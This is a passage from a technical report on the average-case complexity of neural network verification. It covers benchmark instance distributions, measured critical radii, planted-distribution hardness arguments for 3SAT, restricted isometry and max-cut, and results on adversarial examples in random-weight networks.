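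Precision also affects which answer is correct. The organizers of VNN-COMP check counterexamples by running the network in floating-point arithmetic, while many verifiers reason about exact real numbers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove an instance safe while another correctly reported a violation of the relaxed version. Since 2026, the input has to meet its constraints exactly. If the output meets its constraints only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organizers don't use the counterexample to penalise tools that answered "safe". For average-case complexity, we have to choose one kind of arithmetic before the set of unsafe instances is well defined.

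### Choices that determine the box and the property

The centre of the box may be a training image, a test image or a random point. The radius may be a constant, a function of the dimension, or a quantity derived from data. For one VNN-COMP benchmark on text classifiers, the proposers rewrote each sentence in several ways, converted the versions to vectors, and used the smallest box containing all the vectors.

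How people choose the property largely determines the proportion of unsafe instances. One benchmark uses networks with two inputs and one output, and asks whether the output always stays on one side of a random threshold. Ladner and colleagues report that the threshold is about equally likely to lie inside or outside the network's output range, and that a coin toss picks the side. A threshold inside the range makes the instance unsafe whichever side the coin picks, and a threshold outside it makes the instance unsafe half the time. About three quarters of the instances are therefore unsafe, and a certifier on its own must answer "don't know" on all of them.

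Filtering instances after they are drawn changes the distribution. The mildest filter drops inputs that the network already misclassifies, for which the centre of the box is a violation. A benchmark on vision transformers (a type of image classifier) also excludes every image on which a gradient-based attack with 1,000 restarts found a violation and every image that a fast certifier could prove safe, then keeps 100 random images per network from the rest. In a benchmark on power grids, the perturbation size and the allowed error were adjusted after testing whether an attack easily found a violation. When an attack is used to filter or adjust instances, the attack program is part of the definition of the distribution.

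A filter that keeps a fraction a of the instances multiplies the probability of each survivor by 1/a, so an errorless heuristic that fails with probability δ before filtering fails with probability at most δ/a afterwards. In asymptotic theory, filtering therefore can't make an easy problem hard on average if a shrinks no faster than the inverse of a polynomial. The vision-transformer filter can't make a hard problem easy either, if its attack and certifier run in polynomial time, because they have already solved every instance it removes. Filtering can still greatly change a measured average running time. If 99% of instances take one second and 1% take an hour, removing the quick ones raises the average from 37 seconds to 3,600 seconds.

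### Training is a sampling algorithm

With these choices fixed, the whole procedure is a randomized algorithm that takes the size d and a supply of random bits:

1. Draw the training examples from the data source.
2. Draw the initial weights, run the optimizer until the stopping rule applies, and round the result.
3. Draw a centre, compute its class, and build the box and the property.
4. Apply the filter, and start again if it rejects the instance.
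5. Output the network, the box and the property.

The distribution is samplable if generating an instance takes polynomial time. That requires a data source that a program can sample in polynomial time, polynomial limits on the number of examples and training steps, and a fast filter that doesn't reject too often. If the filter keeps a fraction a of the instances, the program needs 1/a attempts on average. Strictly, the program must also stop after a fixed number of attempts, which slightly changes the distribution.

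Nobody knows how to show that a distribution over trained networks is computable in Levin's sense. To calculate the probability of one particular network, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the training sets and seeds that lead to it, and no general shortcut is known for working backward through thousands of optimizer steps. Levin's original theory therefore isn't known to cover trained networks, but the version for samplable distributions does, and so does Impagliazzo and Levin's theorem.

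A distribution over verification instances must be defined over network descriptions, not just over the functions they compute, because two descriptions of the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. For example, Ladner and colleagues describe a tool called Relusplitter that rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to verify.

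### Why MNIST has no size parameter

"Verification on MNIST takes polynomial time on average" is trivially true for any fixed list of networks, because a program can store all the answers. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in many verification experiments, contains 70,000 images. With 12 networks and 200 radii, that makes 168 million robustness instances. A table with one bit per instance takes up 21 megabytes, and looking up an answer takes constant time. Building the table could take centuries, but complexity theory counts only the running time of the finished program.

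An average over these instances can still measure, for example, the share that a verifier solves within an hour. It can't show how running time grows, for the same reason that an experiment on the 20-neuron network couldn't distinguish polynomial from exponential growth.

Network width can serve as a size parameter, but the input dimension stays at 784. For one hidden layer with n neurons, the region-counting algorithm is then polynomial in n, with an exponent of about 784. At n = 100 its bound is about 10^1568 regions, far more than the 2^100 (about 10^30) on/off patterns of the neurons, so the polynomial bound is correct but useless. In a meaningful family, the input dimension has to grow too, for example through a generator that produces images at any resolution.

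Some synthetic benchmarks have a size parameter. Ladner and colleagues describe a collection that encodes random 3SAT formulas with between 2 and 100 variables as networks. Its generator would also work with 1,000 variables, so one can ask how the average verification time grows with the number of variables. The answer would apply to networks that encode formulas, not to trained networks.

### How the radius can change the answer

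The effect of the radius ε is easy to calculate for a neuron in the first hidden layer that computes ReLU(w·x), with no bias and with independent standard Gaussian weights w. The box extends ε from its centre x₀ in each of d = 784 coordinates, and x₀ has Euclidean norm 9, close to that of a typical MNIST image with pixels between 0 and 1. We maximize w·x by raising each coordinate with a positive weight by ε and lowering each coordinate with a negative weight by ε. This adds ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Moving each coordinate the other way subtracts the same amount, so the neuron is unstable exactly when |w·x₀| < ε‖w‖₁.

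The quantity w·x₀ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 9. The sum ‖w‖₁ has mean 784 × √(2/π), or about 626, and a standard deviation of only 17, so we can treat it as constant. At ε = 0.01, the neuron is unstable if w·x₀ is within 6.26 of zero, which has probability 51%.

| Radius ε | ε‖w‖₁ | Neurons unstable | Average on/off patterns, one layer of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62.6 | almost 100% | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
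| 0.01 | 6.26 | 51% | about 10¹⁸ |
| 0.001 | 0.626 | 5.5% | 220 |

The last column is (1 + p)^100, where p is the unstable fraction, by the same reasoning as in the 20-neuron example. The calculation ignores the requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1. Enforcing it would shrink the box, so it could only lower the fractions.

At radius 0.001, a verifier can try every activation pattern. At 0.01 this is infeasible for the same network, but the instances may still be easy for some algorithms. At a large radius, many boxes probably contain violations that a simple search finds quickly, and tight bounds may prove others safe without any splitting. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) includes the fraction of unstable neurons in its "difficulty profile" of an instance, along with measures such as how close the network comes to a violation.

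The choice of centre x₀ also affects how many neurons are unstable. A uniformly random point in [0, 1]^784 has norm about 16, so w·x₀ tends to be further from zero than with the digit-like centre, and at ε = 0.01 only 30% of neurons are unstable instead of 51%.

To turn this into a family, we need a rule for how the radius changes with the dimension d. If the typical pixel value stays the same as d grows, the norm of x₀ grows like √d and ‖w‖₁ grows like d, so the unstable fraction depends on ε√d. At a constant radius, this fraction approaches 1 as d grows. For example, a radius of 0.001 makes 5.5% of neurons unstable at 784 pixels and 51% at 78,400. A radius proportional to 1/√d keeps the fraction constant, so the number of unstable neurons grows with the width of the layer. For a hidden layer of d neurons, the average number of patterns stays bounded if the radius shrinks like d^(−3/2),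 so trying every pattern is an average-polynomial algorithm for networks with that one hidden layer. Papers that report results at a single radius, such as 1/255, don't specify which of these rules applies.

### Measured critical radii

Bosman and colleagues estimated the critical radius of each input instead of choosing a radius in advance. They used 12 fully connected ReLU classifiers for MNIST, all trained without adversarial examples. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and dropped those that the network misclassified, which left 1,147 training and 1,154 test instances in total.

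They searched a grid of 200 radii (0.001, 0.003 and so on up to 0.399). An ordinary binary search runs one query at a time and stalls if that query is slow, so they ran two at once, at radii that split the remaining range into three. If the verifier proves the larger radius safe, the smaller one must be safe too, and the program cancels the query at the smaller radius. If the verifier finds a violation at the smaller radius, the program cancels the query at the larger one. Each query had a limit of one CPU-hour. The estimate is the largest grid radius that the verifier proved safe, so it is a lower bound.

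The estimates were tight for these networks. Only 61 of the 2,301 cases had a gap wider than one grid step between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest with a known violation, due to a timeout or other error. The search took a lot of computation, averaging about 12 queries and three and a half CPU-hours per training image.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level didn't reject the hypothesis that the logarithms of the critical radii are normally distributed (a log-normal distribution). The test measures the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions. With about 100 images, failing to reject the hypothesis is weak support for it. When Bosman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 400 other training images on five networks, the test rejected the log-normal distribution. They attribute this to how the test behaves on large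 samples and on values restricted to a grid. But a larger sample also makes real deviations easier to detect, so it is safer to treat the log-normal distribution as a good approximation than as the true one.

They found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks. Still, in their summary statistics, the average critical radius on test images was lower for ten networks and equal for the other two. Testing each network separately could miss a small, consistent difference. But all 12 comparisons use nearly the same images, so they aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence.

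For a fixed network, we can define a distribution over properties by drawing a correctly classified image and building a box of radius ε around it. The instance is unsafe exactly when ε exceeds the image's critical radius, so the probability of an unsafe instance at each ε is given by the cumulative distribution of critical radii. For one of the networks, the critical radii had mean 0.072 and standard deviation 0.038. If they follow a log-normal distribution with these values, about 6% of instances would be unsafe at radius 0.03, 45% at 0.06 and 90% at 0.12.

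The choice of radius can also reverse a comparison between networks. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of its training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

This distribution has no size parameter, since the networks and images are fixed. It also describes the answers, not the time needed to find them. The two are related. Bosman and colleagues report that verifiers struggle most near the critical radius, where the answer changes from safe to unsafe. But a sampler that produced hard instances by setting every box's radius close to the critical one would first have to find the critical radius, and Weng and colleagues proved that even approximating it is hard in the worst case. So it isn't clear that such a distribution is samplable, unless the sampler builds the network around a boundary it already knows.

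The results for ordinary MNIST networks don't carry over to other training methods and datasets. For two adversarially trained MNIST architectures, the test rejected the log-normal shape in seven of eight samples, and timeouts or other errors left the critical radius uncertain for 31% to 36% of test images. On CIFAR-10, the verifier answered no query at any radius for 19% to 62% of test images, depending on the network. Dropping those images would bias the distribution towards easy instances, and Bosman and colleagues declined to choose images by whether the verifier could handle them.

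### Distributions over inputs inside one property

A distribution over inputs is different from a distribution over instances. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a distribution over inputs to decide which inputs a property should cover. It trains a flow model, an invertible neural network that turns simple random noise into realistic data and can compute the probability density of any input. It then restricts verification to the most typical inputs, such as the highest-density region containing 1% of the probability.

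In their construction, this region corresponds to an ℓ1 ball in the noise space, which linear inequalities describe exactly. The flow model is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, so attaching it to the front of the classifier gives one larger network, which existing verifiers can check over that ball.

They tested this on MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. The property to verify was that the classifier is confident about every image it labels as a particular digit. Without the flow model, the verifier returned counterexamples that looked like noise. When they used the flow model to restrict the inputs to the most typical 1%, the counterexamples resembled real sevens and eights.

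The result is still a single verification instance, and the verifier still has to check every input in the region. The 1% probability sets the size of the region and does not measure how often such instances are hard. To get a distribution over instances, we would also have to randomize the classifier, the digit, the confidence threshold or the flow model.

A small fraction of violating inputs also doesn't make an instance safe. For the two-neuron network from the start of the report, the property y > −0.5 fails for about 36% of uniformly random inputs from the input box, while y > −1.99 fails for about 2 in 100,000. Both instances are unsafe, but random testing would find a violation of the first property almost immediately and would need about 50,000 tries, on average, for the second.

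### Average-case claims that name no distribution

The online guide *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* describes branch-and-bound as exponential in the worst case but "often polynomial average-case through smart pruning", without naming a distribution. As an asymptotic claim, this would need a specific rule for choosing splits and each choice in the table at the start of this section, with growth rules where size matters. It would also need either a proof that the running time meets Levin's condition or measurements over a wide range of sizes, which could support the claim but not prove it. The claim would have to name the distributions instead of saying "often", because no pruning rule can give polynomial average time on networks that encode a problem that is hard on average.

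According to the same guide, running verifiers on graphics processors "dramatically improves constant factors and average-case performance". This could be a claim about a finite benchmark, which would need only a named set of instances, the hardware, the time limit and a rule for counting timeouts. It can't be a claim about complexity, because dividing every running time by 100 changes the expectation in Levin's condition only by a constant factor. If a verifier's work doubles with each unstable neuron, a hundredfold speed-up lets it handle between six and seven more unstable neurons in the same time.

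## Why proving safety can be harder than finding a violation on random instances

When almost every instance in a distribution is safe, someone who wants a guarantee needs to know what fraction an efficient certifier can prove safe. To argue that this fraction is small, theorists construct a planted distribution, whose instances contain a hidden violation, and conjecture that no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from the original. A correct certifier never certifies a planted instance, so an efficient one that certified many random instances would distinguish the two distributions and contradict the conjecture.

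### The planted-distribution argument

Let Q be the distribution of random instances, P the planted distribution, and C a certifier that runs in polynomial time. C answers "safe" with probability a on a draw from Q and b on a draw from P. Let u be the probability that the planting fails and leaves an instance from P safe. Since C never calls an unsafe instance safe, b is at most u.

Now suppose P and Q are computationally indistinguishable, meaning that the probability of any polynomial-time algorithm giving a particular answer differs by at most some small ν between them. C runs in polynomial time, so a ≤ b + ν ≤ u + ν. If u and ν are both 0.001, C proves at most 0.2% of the random instances safe, even if all of them are safe.

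The proof uses three assumptions. First, C must be sound on every instance, including those that Q almost never produces, so the argument doesn't cover a program that is reliable only on typical draws from Q. Second, planted instances must almost always be unsafe. Third, P and Q must be computationally indistinguishable from a single sample. This is the only assumption about computational difficulty, and it is unproven in every example below. To conclude that certification is hard, we also need random instances to be almost always safe, because otherwise C might fail to certify them because they are unsafe.

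The argument excludes more certifiers when the indistinguishability is stronger. If u and ν shrink faster than the inverse of any polynomial, so does the fraction of instances that C can prove safe. Many papers assume only that no efficient test has error probabilities that tend to zero on both distributions. A certifier that proves 90% of random instances safe is consistent with this assumption, because as a test it errs on the other 10%. The weaker assumption therefore excludes only certifiers whose success rate tends to 1. It still excludes average-polynomial algorithms, because such an algorithm would yield an errorless heuristic that fails on at most 1/n of the instances.

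An efficient attack that found the planted violations would distinguish P from Q, because a proposed violation is easy to check and random instances almost never contain one. If no efficient algorithm can distinguish P from Q, an efficient attack's failure is no evidence that an instance is safe.

### Refuting random 3SAT formulas

In 2002 Uriel Feige hypothesised that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute random 3SAT formulas with n variables and Δn clauses, where Δ is any constant. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, define a refutation algorithm as one that answers "satisfiable" on every satisfiable formula and "unsatisfiable" on at least two thirds of random ones. Such an algorithm is a certifier if we treat unsatisfiable formulas as safe instances and satisfying assignments as violations.

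The reduction from 3SAT described at the start turns each formula into a network that is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Random formulas with 10n clauses are almost always unsatisfiable, so nearly all the resulting networks are safe. If Feige's hypothesis is true, no efficient certifier can prove even two thirds of them safe.

Part of the evidence for the hypothesis is that known algorithms need about n^1.5 clauses to prove a formula unsatisfiable. *Certifying solution geometry in random CSPs* (Hsieh, Mohanty and Xu, 2021) reports a matching lower bound for sum-of-squares, a hierarchy of increasingly large semidefinite programs that captures many known techniques. The paper also gives an algorithm that proves a weaker result with n^1.4 clauses: the formula has at most exp(n^0.8) satisfying assignments, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, out of 2^n candidates. This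 excludes almost every assignment, but it doesn't prove the formula unsatisfiable.

Planted formulas provide another kind of evidence, but the obvious planting is easy to detect. It fixes a hidden assignment and draws clauses uniformly from those the assignment satisfies. The three literals in a clause can't all be false, which leaves seven patterns of true and false literals, and 12 of the 21 literals in these patterns are true. Each variable therefore appears with the sign that makes its literal true 4/7 of the time. With 10n clauses, a variable appears about 30 times. The mean squared difference between its numbers of positive and negative appearances is 30 in a uniformly random formula and about 48 in a planted one. Averaging the squared difference over thousands of variables distinguishes the two distributions almost perfectly.

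Researchers therefore look for quiet plantings, which hide such traces. One option is to require an odd number of true literals in every clause. The truth values of any one or two literals in a clause then behave like independent coin tosses, and only all three together give information about the planting. Feldman and colleagues prove that statistical algorithms, which learn about a formula only through averages of functions of a random clause, need at least about n^1.5 clauses to detect this planting. This matches the number of clauses the best refutation algorithms need, up to logarithmic factors.

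But requiring an odd number of true literals in a clause gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination quickly decides whether such equations have a common solution. The lower bound doesn't cover Gaussian elimination because it isn't a statistical algorithm. Replacing a small fraction of the clauses with random ones defeats Gaussian elimination, but the hidden assignment then satisfies only most of the clauses. This is evidence for a weaker hypothesis that Feige also stated, about refuters that must answer "satisfiable" whenever some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the clauses. Such a refuter is much like a certifier that must not certify any network whose output comes close to the threshold.

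### Certifying the restricted isometry property

Engineers who reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements use matrices with the restricted isometry property. A matrix A with M rows and N > M columns has this property if it nearly preserves the length of every vector x with at most s nonzero entries, meaning that ‖Ax‖² lies between (1 − δ)‖x‖² and (1 + δ)‖x‖². Checking this property is a verification problem for a single linear layer whose allowed inputs are the sparse vectors, and it is NP-hard in the worst case.

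A suitably scaled matrix of independent Gaussian entries almost always has the property for s up to a constant times M/log N. *Average-case hardness of RIP certification* (Wang, Berthet and Plan, 2018) requires a certifier to accept at least two thirds of random matrices. A simple certifier computes the largest inner product between two different columns, and works for s up to about √(M/log N). Ignoring constants, if M is one million and N is two million, random matrices have the property up to s ≈ 69,000, but this certifier can prove it only up to s ≈ 260.

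Wang and colleagues prove that if it is hard to detect an unusually dense subgraph hidden in a graph whose edges are chosen by coin tosses, then no polynomial-time certifier can do much better. This assumption is weaker than the better-known planted clique hypothesis, in which the hidden subgraph is a clique. Their proof covers only values of δ that shrink to zero as the matrices grow.

Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020), in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*, cover any fixed δ between 0 and 1. They pick a random sparse vector x and reduce the variance of every row in the direction of x. For δ = 0.4, the planted matrix shrinks the squared length of x to about 21% of its original value, but the property requires at least 60%. They give evidence that detecting this change takes time of about N^(s²/M), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent,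 and an algorithm by Koiran and Zouzias achieves that time. In the example above with s = 10,000, the algorithm would have to search through about 10^472 sets of about 100 columns.

### Certifying bounds on cuts in random graphs

A cut divides the vertices of a graph into two sides, and its size is the number of edges between them. A random d-regular graph is drawn uniformly from all graphs on n vertices in which every vertex has d neighbours. A random split cuts d/4 edges per vertex on average. *Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities* (Bandeira, Banks and colleagues, 2020) summarises results showing that, for large d, the largest cut has about d/4 + 0.763√(d/4) edges per vertex. At d = 100 this is about 28.8. The formula is already close at d = 3, where it gives 94% of the edges and a physics calculation suggests 92%.

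A simple certifier uses the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. If sᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the side of vertex i, the number of edges in the cut is

nd/4 − (1/4)sᵀAs.

The vector s has squared length n, so sᵀAs is at least nλ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of A. No cut of any d-regular graph therefore has more than d/4 + |λ|/4 edges per vertex, and λ is computable in polynomial time. In random d-regular graphs, λ is almost always close to −2√(d − 1), which gives a bound of about d/4 + √(d/4), or 29.97 at d = 100.

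To argue that no efficient certifier does better, Bandeira and colleagues hide a large cut in a d-regular graph. The usual method fixes the two sides and the total number of edges between them, then draws the rest of the graph at random. At d = 100, efficient algorithms detect such a cut once it exceeds 27.5 edges per vertex. Random graphs already have cuts of 28.8 edges per vertex, so this planting gives no evidence that certification is hard. The planted cut is easy to detect because a vector that combines the planted sides with chance fluctuations in the graph produces a more extreme eigenvalue than the planted sides alone.

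Their alternative also fixes the number of neighbours that each vertex has on either side. At d = 100, every vertex can have exactly 41 neighbours on its own side and 59 on the other, for a cut of 29.5 edges per vertex. The vector s is then an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue −18, because the labels of a vertex's neighbours add up to 41 − 59 = −18 times its own label. Every 100-regular graph has the eigenvalue 100. The other eigenvalues of a random 100-regular graph lie between about −19.9 and 19.9, so −18 does not stand out. A 40–60 division would give −20, just outside this range.

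Efficient algorithms can detect this exact regularity algebraically, so Bandeira and colleagues rewire a small constant fraction of the edges by repeatedly picking two edges and exchanging their endpoints. They conjecture that, for any such fraction, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the planted graphs from random ones with error tending to zero, provided that the planted eigenvalue was inside the random range. If so, no efficient certifier can prove a bound below 29.5 edges per vertex for nearly all random 100-regular graphs.

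### Low-degree polynomials as evidence

Nobody can currently prove indistinguishability assumptions like these, and a proof would imply P ≠ NP. Researchers instead prove that restricted classes of algorithms cannot distinguish the distributions.

The low-degree method considers algorithms that compute a polynomial of degree at most D in the input's entries and compare the result with a cutoff. For each polynomial, it divides the mean under the planted distribution by the root mean square under the random one. If the largest possible ratio stays bounded as the instances grow, no polynomial of degree at most D reliably separates the two distributions.

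The test for uniformly planted 3SAT squares the difference between each variable's positive and negative appearances. These differences are linear in the clause counts, so the test is a polynomial of degree 2. If we add up the squares and subtract 30 for each variable, the result has mean 0 on random formulas and about 18n on planted ones. At n = 10,000, the planted mean is about 184,000, while the typical size on random formulas is only about 4,300. The ratio of the planted mean to this typical size grows like √n, so a low-degree polynomial detects this planting.

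Degrees around log n matter because they are enough to detect an unusual eigenvalue. Suppose a 100-regular graph with a million vertices has an eigenvalue of −22. The sum of the L-th powers of all eigenvalues equals the trace of A^L, which is a polynomial of degree L in the entries of A. Every such graph has the eigenvalue 100, so a test can subtract its contribution. For even L from 138 upward, 22^L alone exceeds the combined contribution of up to a million eigenvalues between −19.9 and 19.9. The required degree grows in proportion to log n, so a ratio that stays bounded at degrees well above log n rules out tests based on extreme eigenvalues.

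For the planted sparse vector, Ding and colleagues show that the ratio stays bounded up to degrees of about s²/M. To turn this into a lower bound on the running time of all algorithms, they rely on the low-degree conjecture that when such polynomials fail on a "natural" problem, every algorithm of comparable running time fails too. They support it by noting that polynomials of degree about log N succeed wherever the best known polynomial-time algorithms do, for problems such as finding hidden cliques, communities in networks and sparse patterns in noisy data. But the conjecture is informal, and they don't define which problems count as natural.

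Suppose every clause has an odd number of true literals under the planted assignment. With fewer than about n^1.5 clauses, the low-degree method predicts that detecting the planting is hard, but Gaussian elimination does it easily. The prediction matches the best known algorithms only when some clauses are replaced with random ones. Low-degree bounds are therefore only evidence about algorithms in general, though they are unconditional theorems about polynomials.

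For cuts, Bandeira and colleagues use low-degree polynomials only on a Gaussian version of the problem, in which a symmetric matrix of random noise replaces the adjacency matrix. There the ratio stays bounded for all degrees that grow more slowly than n/log n, which suggests that improving on the eigenvalue bound takes nearly exponential time. For graphs, they prove that certain semidefinite programs, which compare a graph's small-scale statistics with those of the planted model, fail exactly when the planted eigenvalue lies inside the random range. This theorem covers the planting before rewiring. They also analyse belief propagation, an algorithm that repeatedly updates guesses about each vertex's side, but only for four or more sides, so the result doesn't apply to two-sided cuts.

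### A network whose maximum is the largest cut

These results about graphs apply to neural networks through a construction that Soltanalian describes. For a graph with n vertices, the network has one input per vertex and two hidden neurons per edge, and its output is the sum over all edges of

ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ).

At most one of these two terms is nonzero, and their sum is |xᵢ − xⱼ|. When every input is 0 or 1, an edge contributes 1 if its endpoints have different values and 0 otherwise, so the output is the size of a cut. The maximum over the unit box is therefore at least the size of the largest cut.

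The network's maximum output is also no larger than the maximum cut. If we fix all inputs except one, the output is a sum of absolute values and so a convex function of the remaining input. A convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at an endpoint, so we can move that input to 0 or 1 without lowering the output. Doing this for each input in turn gives a point with only zeros and ones, whose output is the size of a cut and is at least as large as the original output.

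For a triangle, the point (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) gives an output of 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.2. Moving the first input to 0 raises the output to 1.8, and then moving the second to 1 raises it to 2, the size of the largest cut of a triangle. The third input can then move to 0 or 1 without changing the output.

Soltanalian considers worst-case graphs, and Bandeira and colleagues don't discuss networks, so the following combination of the two is this report's own inference. Each instance uses the network built from a random 100-regular graph on n vertices, which has n inputs and 100n hidden neurons. The allowed inputs are the unit box, and the property is that the output is at most 29.3n.

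A counting argument that doesn't rely on the large-d formula shows that nearly all these instances are safe. There are at most 2^n ways to split the vertices, and each split cuts more than 29.3n edges with probability at most about 2^(−1.07n). The probability that at least one split does so is therefore at most about 2^(−0.07n), which tends to zero as n grows.

The planted distribution is formed by rewiring the 41–59 graphs with 0.05n exchanges. Each exchange removes at most two edges from the planted cut, so at least 29.5n − 0.1n = 29.4n cut edges remain and every planted instance is unsafe. The network is easy to build from the graph, so an efficient certifier for these networks would also give one for cuts. If the conjecture of Bandeira and colleagues holds, no polynomial-time certifier can prove safety for a fraction of the random instances that tends to 1, and this distributional problem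 has no average-polynomial algorithm.

The difficulty depends on the threshold. At d = 100, with thresholds in edges per vertex:

| Threshold | Random instances | What efficient algorithms can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 28.2 | Unsafe | Simple eigenvector rounding should find a violation |
| 28.2 to 28.8 | Unsafe | Finding a violation takes a better search |
| 28.8 to 29.5 | Safe | Conjecturally, no certifier proves nearly all of them safe |
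| 29.5 to 29.97 | Safe | The eigenvalue bound is too weak, and the conjecture doesn't apply |
| Above 29.97 | Safe | The eigenvalue bound proves nearly all of them safe |

Eigenvector rounding computes the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue and sets each input to 1 if its entry is positive and to 0 otherwise. The figure of 28.2 is a rough estimate that treats entries at neighbouring vertices as Gaussian variables with correlation −0.199. Two such variables have opposite signs with probability 56.4%, and multiplying this by the 50 edges per vertex gives 28.2. On this estimate, even a simple search comes within about 0.6 of the true maximum. The eigenvalue bound is about 1.2 away, and no efficient certifier can get closer than about 0.7 if the conjecture holds.

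A standard verifier would start from a much looser bound. The input to every hidden neuron can range from −1 to 1, so all 100n neurons are unstable, and the usual linear upper bounds for the two neurons of an edge add up to 1. The first bound on the output is therefore the number of edges, or 50 per vertex. A verifier that reconstructed the graph from the weights could prove a bound of 29.97 per vertex by computing one eigenvalue. So a standard verifier's failure to prove a threshold of 35 is a weakness of the method, not evidence that the instances are hard.

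The range from 29.5 to 29.97 is unsettled because each vertex must have a whole number of neighbours on each side, so the planted cut can't come closer to the eigenvalue bound. As d grows, this gap becomes negligible compared with √d. For small d, efficient algorithms can sometimes prove a tighter bound than the eigenvalue bound. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) prove in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* that an efficient certifier can show that the largest cut in a random 4-regular graph contains at most 91.6% of the edges, while the eigenvalue bound gives 93.3%. Under a related conjecture by Kunisky and Yu, no efficient certifier can prove a bound below 91.1%.

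These networks are very different from the ones people want to verify. They are untrained, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and the only randomness is in which inputs share a hidden neuron. The property is also artificial, because its threshold was chosen to fall between the largest cut and the bound efficient certifiers can prove. The hardness is conjectured, and even if the conjecture is true, some efficient certifier might prove half of the instances safe. For trained networks, researchers have established a similar kind of indistinguishability under cryptographic assumptions.

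## Networks with random weights

The simplest distribution over networks draws every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution. Defining it requires little more than an architecture, a variance and a rounding rule. Training usually starts from weights like these, so results about them apply to most real networks before their first training step. Gaussian weights also make calculations tractable. If w is a vector of independent Gaussian weights with equal variance and x is a fixed input, then the part of w perpendicular to x is independent of w·x. A proof can therefore condition on which neurons x activates and still treat the perpendicular part of each weight vector as Gaussian.

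This distribution leaves out the data. A random network's output on a photograph has nothing to do with what the photograph shows, so robustness can only mean that the output keeps its arbitrary sign when the photograph is perturbed. Training also makes the weights depend on one another, which the calculations below don't account for.

### One gradient step usually finds a violation

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of k neurons:

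f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)].

Each coordinate of each weight vector wᵢ is Gaussian with variance 1/d, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ψ is the activation function. The input x has length √d, so every wᵢ·x is a standard Gaussian.

With ReLU, about half of the neurons are on, and the average of ReLU(wᵢ·x)² is ½. The output f(x) is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ½, so |f(x)| is typically about 0.7. The gradient of f at x, which gives the direction and rate of steepest increase, also has length about 0.7, because its expected squared length is the expected fraction of neurons that are on. If f were exactly linear, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ along the gradient line would bring the output to zero. This ratio behaves like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, so it is below 2 for about 95% of networks, whatever the dimension. An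 input with 784 pixels has length 28, so a step of length 1 changes it by less than 4%.

It remains to show that f is nearly linear over that distance. Moving x by 1 in a direction chosen without looking at the weights changes each neuron's input by about 1/√d, or 0.036 at d = 784, while the neurons' inputs are spread over a range of about 1. Only about 1.1% of the neurons switch on or off, so the gradient hardly changes. But the gradient direction depends on the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with high probability, the gradient changes little anywhere within a distance much smaller than √d from x. For smooth activations, they show that second derivatives are at most about 1/√d in every direction, up to logarithmic factors. ReLU has no second derivative at 0, so for ReLU networks they compare gradients directly over a fine grid of directions and displacements.

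The theorem holds for any failure probability γ that isn't too small for the given d and k. With probability at least 1 − γ over the weights, a single gradient step of length at most a constant times √(log(1/γ)) flips the sign of the output.

For ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues note that the step can follow the fixed direction a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ instead of the gradient at x, and only the choice between forwards and backwards depends on x. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the network is a linear function plus a sum of absolute values, and the fixed direction is parallel to the gradient of the linear part. That gradient has length about ½, compared with 0.7 for the gradient at x, so the step has to be about 1.4 times as long.

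### Other widths, depths and architectures

For ReLU, the result of Bubeck and colleagues requires a width k between about d log² d and exp(d^0.24). For smooth activations, it allows any width that grows with d but stays subexponential in d. Daniely and Shacham had earlier proved that gradient descent with many small steps succeeds on ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Neither result covers ReLU networks with widths close to d, or networks with widths exponential in d.

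Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, closed both gaps. Their theorem for one hidden layer holds for any width that grows with d, however fast, and for any non-constant continuous activation whose derivative exists almost everywhere, is almost everywhere continuous, and grows no faster than a polynomial. They show that f is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in all directions around x. The gradient depends on the weights only through a few projections of the weight matrix, such as the neurons' inputs wᵢ·x. They fix those projections, treat the remaining components as independent Gaussians, and calculate the joint distribution of the output before and after a step along the gradient. They also prove a version for networks with more layers. An upper limit on width would have left open the possibility that extremely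 wide networks are more robust, which their result rules out.

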